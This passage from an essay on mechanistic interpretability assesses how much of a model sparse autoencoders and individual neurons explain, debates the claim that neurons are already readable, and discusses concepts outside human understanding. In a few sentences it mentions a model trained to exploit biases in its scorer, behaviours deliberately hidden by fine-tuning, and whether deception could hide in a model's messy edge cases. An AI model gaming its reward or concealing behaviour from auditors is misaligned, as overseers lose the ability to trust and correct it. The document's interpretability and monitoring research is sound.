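Another way to measure coverage, as with the London boroughs, is to list things the model demonstrably knows about and count how many have their own feature. Templeton and colleagues also did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. A dictionary with N live features tended to have a feature for a concept if it occurred more than about once every N tokens. For a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live features.

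That is about 85 times as many features as Sonnet's largest dictionary had. If compute grows with the number of features to the power 1.65, as it did for GPT-4, a dictionary that size would take about 1,500 times as much compute to train well. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected finding every feature in every layer with their methods to take much more compute than training the model did.

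A combination of other features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Features for London, local government and a particular part of the city, for example, might together reproduce the activations for a borough quite well. But someone who searches the dictionary for a feature for that borough won't find one. The same would be true of a rare poison or an obscure piece of malware, which a safety team may care about more.

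This kind of count is also limited because people have to write the list. They can count the missing boroughs because they already know all the boroughs, but nobody can write such a list for machine-only concepts.

### Circuits that make sense to the people who trace them

An attribution graph may not explain a model's answer even if researchers understand every feature in it. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's neurons in every layer with a cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. Attribution graphs use error nodes to account for the difference. If most of the influence on an answer passes through those nodes, the graph mainly attributes the answer to computation the transcoder didn't learn.

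The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one token rather than another, because researchers freeze the attention patterns by design. They can still see what information moved from one token to another. But if the hard part of a question is finding the right sentence in a long document, the missing explanation may be most of what they wanted to know.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its graphs gave the Anthropic researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is a share of the prompts, not of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose the prompts, most of which were short, and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. Their published examples come from the prompts that worked, and they wrote that even these examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. But they checked their explanations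 by intervening on the original model, so the evidence for faithfulness is considerably better than the evidence for coverage.

### Competition from simpler methods

Low coverage might not matter much if the features researchers find are the useful ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this and published negative results in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to an open Gemma 2 model, including kinds of prompts the detector had not seen in training.

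The competing method was a linear probe, a single direction in the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples without using a dictionary. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a handful of SAE features did clearly worse on those prompts, and training the autoencoder on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse than the one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary must have discarded some of the relevant information. Harmful intent is an ordinary concept, and the model plainly represented it, since the probe on the original activations could detect it.

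The comparison was slightly unfair to dictionaries, because training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it, whereas a dictionary might reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. But the result weakened the case for dictionaries as everyday monitoring tools, and the team gave them lower priority. By December 2025, the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering in general, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

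### The argument that neurons were readable all along

These coverage problems all arise because a dictionary is a second network that only approximates the model. Researchers accepted the approximation because they thought they had no choice. Bricken and colleagues had concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding because so many were polysemantic.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, now thinks this was a mistake. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily and that people can mostly read neurons as they are. If so, researchers don't need the approximation. The neurons reproduce their own activations exactly, so variance explained no longer distinguishes a good explanation from a bad one. Coverage then depends on how many neurons researchers can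 describe correctly and how much of the model's behaviour those descriptions account for.

Earlier counts of readable neurons varied widely. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* describes a test in which people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35 per cent of a model's neurons, or 60 per cent after researchers changed its activation function. The change may also have made the remaining features harder to read. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project from the same year, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

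Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, the image network in *Zoom In*. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and had seemed to mix unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. He also reconsiders the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. He had thought this stored the car feature for later layers to retrieve, but now finds that nothing in the later layers reads that combination.

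He then retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 per cent. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

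Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two sides often do different things, so he counts each as a separate pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

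Whether a neuron seems to mix several jobs depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata believes that most apparent mixtures come from neurons that start by detecting one thing and extend to related things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas, so researchers need to show that the neuron actually developed through those steps. Cammarata did some of this by retraining the original InceptionV1 and following the least interpretable neurons he could find. He found that they extended to neighbouring features.

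He acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure is imprecise. It varies with the depth of the layer and the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He describes the number as a general indication, and included it partly because early reviewers felt they had no reference point without one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron cover two unrelated subjects, but it promotes the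 same name in both. Measured by output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

### What the companion paper tested

Goodfire's detailed evidence came in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90 per cent estimate. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

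They first tested how many neurons the model needs by keeping the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts for each token and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. On the rough scaling rate used above, that is equivalent to training the model with a little over half the compute, compared with a tenth for GPT-4's dictionary. But this test was much easier, because the surviving neurons kept their exact activations and nobody had to know what any of them represented. The result shows that an explanation could leave out most neurons on a given token without losing much, but the remaining neurons still have to be explained.

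Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these patterns into what they call modes. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. "Most" is a weaker claim than "90 per cent", and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

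AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. Given only a description, a model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron responds to passages about the Titanic, the vague description "ships" would separate them very well from random text but not from passages about other ships. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand and the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds of passage, then among 1,000 passages it would probably find the right one but also flag about 50 wrong ones.

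The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activations that a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. These guesses repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because a description that merely sounded right would not restore the neuron's effect. But the evidence covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its activations, and their descriptions are less precise outside that range. The 73 per cent figure also comes from replacing a single neuron. If researchers replaced every neuron with a simulation, the errors might accumulate, as they do with dictionaries at many layers.

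In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. This is hard to do with a description that only happens to fit the examples it came from.

The practical results so far look rather like Google DeepMind's results for SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better at other tasks, steering a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helping an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training.

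### Testing sparsity on 23 models

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from a single model, so they can't show how sparsity changes as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

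In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
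|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Anyone who wants to explain an answer has to deal with the number of neurons, not the share. A person who could read and absorb one neuron's description every second would take about 80 hours to get through the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token.

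The 7.8 per cent figure also excludes the shared expert in Goodfire's model, which processes every token and which the original test left intact. Once inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons. When they ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed 12 per cent, which is still a small share but about one and a half times the published figure.

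They also suspected that the router was making neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, nobody sees how the expert's neurons would respond to others. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the finding may not apply to it.

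inneratom-ai counted neurons without labelling them, so none of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

The essay had many admirers, but other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. According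 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also complained that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata and Hilton can both be right because their figures measure different things. Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neuron poles that have one main function. Hilton's 0.01 per cent is a share of everything that goes on inside a model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 0.01 per cent of them would be about 160, and automated tools have long since labelled far more neurons than that in other models. Hilton's figure therefore makes sense only as an estimate of how much of the mechanism researchers understand, including how neurons combine to produce behaviour. It is best read as "almost none", because there is no agreed unit for measuring that understanding.

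The two figures can be far apart for a computer program. A large program consists of millions of machine instructions, each of which does one thing, such as add two numbers or copy a number to another place in memory. Anyone with the processor's manual can work out what any single instruction does. The program would therefore score 100 per cent by a count like Cammarata's, even though the reader might not know what the program is for, such as whether it edits photographs or steals passwords.

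A neuron for Colorado is much more informative than an instruction to add two numbers. But the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B can form more than a trillion pairs, and most of the work of explaining the model is finding out which combinations matter. Neuron counts also leave out the attention layers. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

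If the 90 per cent figure holds up, it would be real progress on a narrower problem than many readers of the essay assumed. Researchers would have a better starting point than a dictionary that discards part of what the model computes, but the figure would not show that they can explain most of what a large model does. Existing tests don't come close to showing that either.

Cammarata and the team behind the companion paper work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and benefits commercially if customers believe that large models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. But Goodfire has also had a commercial interest in methods that don't rely on neurons. It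 once offered the public an SAE-based tool for steering Llama 3, which it retired in February 2026, according to a note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire's stake in whether large models are readable is a reason to want outside checks, especially on the trillion-parameter models, for which the published evidence is thinnest.

Those checks will need a wider range of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations where a model does something new, so descriptions that hold up on ordinary documents may not help when they are needed most. The post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests judging an explanation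 by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. inneratom-ai are preparing a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

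## Conceptual reach: what it means for a concept to lie outside the human ontology

Researchers can check coverage against things they already know, such as the London boroughs. Conceptual reach is about concepts people don't already have, so it is harder to define and much harder to test.

### Two overlapping sets

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, draw the human and machine ontologies as two overlapping circles, H and M. Machine-only concepts are in the part of M that lies outside H. They use "concept" broadly to cover ways of grouping things, ways of judging them, and skills. They also doubt that the concepts in the overlap are really the same for humans and machines. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues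 think that what it tracks probably differs systematically from human sentiment.

The circles don't specify whose concepts belong in H. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. University students now learn the concepts that explanation requires, so H changes over time. H is also always much larger than what any one person knows. A safety researcher who finds a feature for an obscure chemical reaction can ask a chemist about it, but has nobody to ask about a machine-only concept.

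What lies outside H also depends on whether H includes everything people could build from the concepts they have. Few people have ever thought about left-handed bishops who own purple bicycles, but anyone can understand the idea at once. If H includes all such combinations, however long, almost nothing lies outside it, because a person can describe any finite set of things by listing its members. A narrower H, limited to concepts that someone already has, leaves out many trivial new ones, but it is more useful as long as one also asks how hard each new concept is to learn.

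A person has learned a concept when they can recognise new cases of it and reason with it, for example by combining it with other concepts or noticing where it doesn't apply. A method has conceptual reach if it can teach people concepts they previously lacked. Labelling a feature doesn't teach people the concept. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words as part of the solution, but they accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

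### Concepts as sets of inputs

Philosophers disagree about whether a concept is an abstract object or just the collection of things it applies to. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat it as the collection, because researchers usually interpret features by looking at the examples that activate them. On this definition, the human concept "begins with *b*" is the set of all tokens that begin with *b*, and a feature is the set of all tokens that activate it. Anyone can then measure how far the two differ by counting. One common score is

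F1 = 2 × shared / (2 × shared + missed + extra)

where "shared" is the number of tokens in both sets, "missed" is the number only in the human set, and "extra" is the number only in the feature's set. Suppose that 100 tokens begin with *b*, and that a feature is active on 90 of them and on 60 other tokens. Its score is 180 / 250, or 0.72. A perfect match would score 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared human and machine concepts in this way for 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these features closely matched their letter. The one for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to stand roughly for "*b* near the start". A rule meant to describe it scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing,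 but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

The mismatch may come partly from the autoencoders, which only approximate the model. But even if it comes entirely from the model, a low score shows that two concepts differ, not that people would struggle to learn the unfamiliar one. For example, "*b* near the start" matches no ordinary spelling concept very well, but it is easy to learn.

The definition also can't distinguish between concepts that apply to exactly the same things. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but "equal sides" and "equal angles" are different ideas, and it took a proof to connect them. A method could therefore identify exactly what a feature applies to without showing how the model determines this.

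### Four grades of difficulty

Concepts outside the human ontology can be anywhere from easy to impossible to learn. It helps to separate four grades.

| Grade | What a person would need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | A short explanation | Fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other |
| Difficult | Long study | Electronics, for someone living in the year 500 |
| Oversized | More memory than people have | A group of patients defined by a weighted sum of 40,000 gene readings |
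| Ungraspable | A different kind of mind | A mortgage, for a dog |

The boundary between concepts that lack a name and concepts that are hard to understand is blurred even among human languages. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which means a sense of warmth and cosiness, often in company. English has no single word for it, but most English speakers can understand it from that description. They also mention the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and can include hatred as well as love. A description of *jeong* conveys less, and understanding it may take years among people who use the word.

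Whether a difficult concept is within reach also depends on the learner. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. A concept inside that gap is teachable now, while one beyond it may become teachable once the learner has mastered something else.

Oversized concepts are different because every ingredient may be familiar. A doctor knows what a gene reading is and how to add numbers, and a computer could tell the doctor whether a patient belongs to the group. But the doctor could not keep 40,000 weights in mind or see from them why these patients belong together. If a later discovery showed that all the patients had the same undiagnosed infection, one phrase could replace the list of weights, and the concept would count as unnamed or merely difficult instead of oversized. Researchers can't rule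 out such a discovery in advance, because no general procedure finds the shortest description of an arbitrary set of data.

### Whether anything is ungraspable

At first sight, any machine concept seems graspable, because a neural network is a long list of simple arithmetic steps that a person with enough time and paper could carry out. At one multiplication a second, producing one token from a trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter once would take about 32,000 years, but a lack of time doesn't make a concept impossible to grasp.

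Carrying out the steps of a computation isn't the same as understanding it. If grasping a concept means being able to do the arithmetic, every concept is graspable, but that doesn't help interpretability, since researchers can already inspect every step. If it means holding the whole concept in mind at once, oversized concepts already can't be grasped, and a separate grade is unnecessary.

In a narrower sense, a concept lies outside the human ontology if people could not learn to recognise and reason with it even with unlimited time, notes, computers and patient teachers. This idea isn't contradictory, since dogs can't learn what a mortgage is, however much time they have. It is harder to say whether people, who have language and writing, also have limits of this kind.

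Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call concepts outside the human ontology alien, and define them as machine-only concepts that matter to the model's computation but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They also adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model mistake an input for one that has the property.

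These conditions are hard to apply to an ungraspable concept. To check whether activations carry information about a property, researchers normally need examples that people have labelled for that property, and nobody could label examples of a concept that nobody grasps. Researchers could still silence a direction in the activations and find that the model gets worse at its task. This would show that the direction matters for the task, but not whether it stands for an ungraspable concept or an ordinary one that nobody has recognised yet.

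After a talk in 2024, someone asked Neel Nanda whether he had ever tried to disprove the hypothesis that networks are understandable. He replied that this is very hard, because a failure may just be a "skill issue" on the researcher's part (Nanda, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, published transcript). Repeated failures to explain a concept don't prove that it is ungraspable, because a later success could still show that it was graspable after all. So researchers may never be able to confirm an example of an ungraspable concept, even though the idea is coherent.

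### Larger, better and stranger

People often call an AI system superhuman without saying whether they mean that it has a huge number of parameters, does better than people at some task, or uses concepts people lack. A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a larger model may do worse than a smaller one with better training, and a system can outperform everyone while using only familiar concepts.

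Some machines outperform people through speed, search or memory alone. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, a route planner uses roads, distances and speed limits to compare far more routes than a driver could, and a database can recall millions of addresses. Anyone who wanted to understand one of the answers could check it in terms they already knew, though it might take a long time.

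Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because these machines do things that people, by definition, don't yet know how to do. But people can also fail at a task because they are too slow or forget too much. Someone who can't compare a billion routes still has the concept of a route. To show that a system relies on new concepts, researchers have to examine both how it works and how well it performs.

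A system can also be small and unremarkable at its task, yet use a method that looks very strange.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, a task a calculator could do. Counting modulo 113 goes back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). People do the same thing with a 12-hour clock when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. A network with these dimensions has roughly 227,000 parameters.

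Most people would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead represents each number as a position on a circle and adds the angles. Because angles wrap around the circle, it doesn't need a separate subtraction. It does this in three steps.

First, it converts each input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* sets how many times the position goes round the circle as *a* runs through its range. The network then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

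cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With only one value of *k*, some wrong answer would always score about 0.998, almost tying with the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five waves peak together only at the right answer. For 100 + 50, if each wave has equal weight, the right answer, 37, scores 5 and its neighbour 38 scores about −2.

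Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network repeated at regular intervals, so they applied a Fourier transform, a standard way to split a signal into waves. To test their explanation, they removed the five important frequencies, and the network then did no better than chance. Removing the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

The example shows a weakness in defining concepts as sets. Judging by the answers alone, the network's set of correct sums is practically identical to a schoolchild's, with an F1 of about 1. The difference appears only inside the network. One neuron's activation, for instance, repeats 42 times as an input goes once through its range, and nobody learns addition in terms of such cycles.

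Once researchers had worked out the method, they could see that it was at most an unnamed concept. In his talk, Nanda says the whole algorithm fits on one slide. Its ingredients had been in the human ontology for centuries, and only their use for this kind of addition was surprising. But researchers who had never heard of Fourier transforms might have concluded that the network was incomprehensible, because the pattern is much harder to see without applying one.

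Something like this happened with multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. That impression came from using a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies mattered, and the networks turned out to be converting multiplication into addition of exponents, which also repeat in a cycle. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, just as 2 × 4 = 8 is.

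Both cases are encouraging because methods that looked strange became clear once researchers found the right mathematics. But both tasks can be defined in one line, and the mathematics already existed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort for a tiny network with a single circuit. Researchers also can't assume that one explanation fits every network that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different ways of adding.

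### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns intelligent systems that contain implicit explanations of the world and fall within some "explanatory complexity class". In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of these systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it.

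The conjecture allows people good explanations, memory aids, cognitive tools and as much time as they need. On the strong version, concepts that now look alien would turn out to be unnamed, difficult or oversized. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to computational universality. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued that explanation has a similar universality. If he is right, a dog can't understand a mortgage because it is below a threshold that people have already passed.

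Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim to have shown any of this. They offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, and they leave both the proof and the definition of the complexity class to future work. The missing definition matters a great deal because the principle is trivially true if the class includes only systems that people can understand, but a very bold claim if it includes every future AI system. Modular addition offers little support for the bolder claim.

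The comparison with computers is also incomplete, because one computer can run another's program without understanding it. Similarly, the person with 32,000 years of arithmetic could produce a token without knowing why it was the right one. This kind of universality guarantees that people could reproduce what a machine does. Explanatory universality would also have to guarantee that they could understand it, and nobody has shown how the first kind leads to the second.

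The weak form is easier to believe but harder to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" might refer to variance explained, which can miss rare but dangerous behaviour here, as it does for dictionaries. They still regard the weak form as essential to the field, and think interpretability researchers should consider working on something else if it is false.

### The case against a short summary

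Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are sceptical for reasons that would apply even if every concept in a model were familiar. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a compression of about a billion to one. They argue that if such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

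They expect a shorter explanation to leave out the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and dangerous failures often happen in these situations. They quote the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

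People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may be unable to say why, though many small influences affected the choice. The driver's concepts are human by definition, so even if researchers showed that a model had no machine-only concepts, they might still be unable to explain what it did.

The modular addition network's parameters would take up nearly a megabyte at four bytes each, but a short paragraph can describe its algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas, its loss rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy didn't change. A network can therefore be far larger than the shortest good explanation of what it does. But the compression here is closer to a thousand to one than a billion to one, and modular addition has a one-line definition, which nobody expects to find for everything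 people say.

A better reply is that people rarely need to explain a whole model at once. Much of what a language model stores may be separate facts, each of which can be understood without memorising the rest. Someone who asks why a model refused a request needs an explanation of that refusal, not of everything the model has learned. The argument from compression gives strong reason to doubt that a model can be summarised both briefly and completely, but much weaker reason to doubt that particular questions about it have short answers.

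Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the more general objection that faithful explanations become too complicated to use as systems grow. Potts points out that neural networks are deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. But biologists often succeed by working at a higher level than individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do much the same by studying patterns across many neurons.

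Edge cases are a problem for any short explanation. Nanda accepts in his talk that explaining 99.9 per cent of a model's performance will probably mean dealing with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, but he thinks people can often understand the broad strokes. When someone asked why deceptive behaviour wouldn't be hidden in that tail, he replied that the more important something is to a model, the more likely it is to have its own circuitry. He called this an intuition that nobody had tested.

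## Where human concepts enter the methods

If a language model had a concept that humans lack, researchers could miss it even after their dictionary had found its direction, because people, or models writing for people, name the directions that training produces. Conceptual reach therefore depends on which steps could proceed without a matching human concept.

| Step | Does it need a human concept? | What can happen to an unfamiliar concept |
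|---|---|---|
| Choosing the texts | No, but people choose the subjects | It never comes up |
| Training the dictionary | No | It gets a feature if it is roughly linear and sparse |
| Collecting the strongest examples | No | The examples show only part of it |
| Writing a label | Yes | It gets the name of something familiar |
| Scoring the label | Yes | The familiar name scores well, or the feature looks like noise |
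| Choosing what to report | Usually | Researchers leave it out |

### Finding a direction

A dictionary can learn only from the activations that its training texts produce. In a comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay about the Sonnet dictionaries, a researcher described training a sparse autoencoder only on chess data, using a model fine-tuned on chess. All its features were about chess. People can include texts that evoke a concept without understanding it, and a large sample of the web covers many things its compilers never thought of. But people wrote most of that text for other people, so it may almost never activate a new concept that a model forms in a task like designing proteins.

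This can happen even with human ideas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the AI agents that used it to investigate the model didn't find one for the idea that connected those habits.

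Training the dictionary requires no human concepts, because its loss doesn't depend on whether anyone has a word for a feature. Optimists are right to stress this, since a dictionary, unlike a linear probe, can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Researchers can also keep an unnamed feature and return to it years later if someone works out what it represents.

Zhang and colleagues argue that if a concept is a set of inputs, then the inputs that activate a feature already form a concept. On that definition, a feature that responds to both tigers and cars mixes two ideas only by the standards of human vocabulary.

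But the search does make assumptions about the shape of a concept. In an autoencoder that uses ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Researchers can combine features by looking for inputs that activate all of them, which picks out a region with flat sides. Zhang and colleagues show that such a region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the examples of a concept form a ring around examples of something else, no such combination can include the whole ring and leave out the middle. The top-k rule allows more irregular regions.

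Sparsity restricts the search further. A feature for a concept that mattered slightly on almost every token would incur the sparsity penalty almost everywhere, which pushes training toward spreading the concept over other features or leaving it in the reconstruction error.

The assumptions of linearity and sparsity do not refer to human concepts, but readability has influenced which methods researchers trust, including the loss that Templeton and colleagues used. If human concepts happen to be unusually linear and sparse, judging methods by readability favours methods that detect human concepts but miss other things.

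### Examples and labels

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens for text that activated each feature and collected 15 excerpts, including the ten strongest, with ten tokens of context on either side. A program can do this without being given a concept to look for, but the excerpts limit what a reader can notice. Some features were too rare to yield 15 excerpts, and many didn't respond reliably to their own excerpts without the surrounding text. Tian and colleagues removed both kinds from a sample of 10,000 features in a million-feature dictionary, leaving 2,061. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. A feature for a pattern that runs through a long document could be removed at this step even though the dictionary contained it.

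The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be unrepresentative. One of the best-known features in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* roughly estimates from Anthropic's graph that the bridge's name fits less than 10 per cent of the feature's activations. By Anthropic's ratings, the typical passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The writer compares naming features after their strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid", and worries that the practice "gives a false sense of security".

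A commenter replied that removing a feature's weak activations changes the model's predictions less than removing its strong ones. The name may therefore be a fair guide to the feature's largest effects. But anyone who wants to know whether the feature also has an unfamiliar meaning should look at the passages the name doesn't fit.

Writing a label is the first step that requires human concepts, because the reader has to understand the words. This is still true when a language model writes the label, as long as a person will read it.

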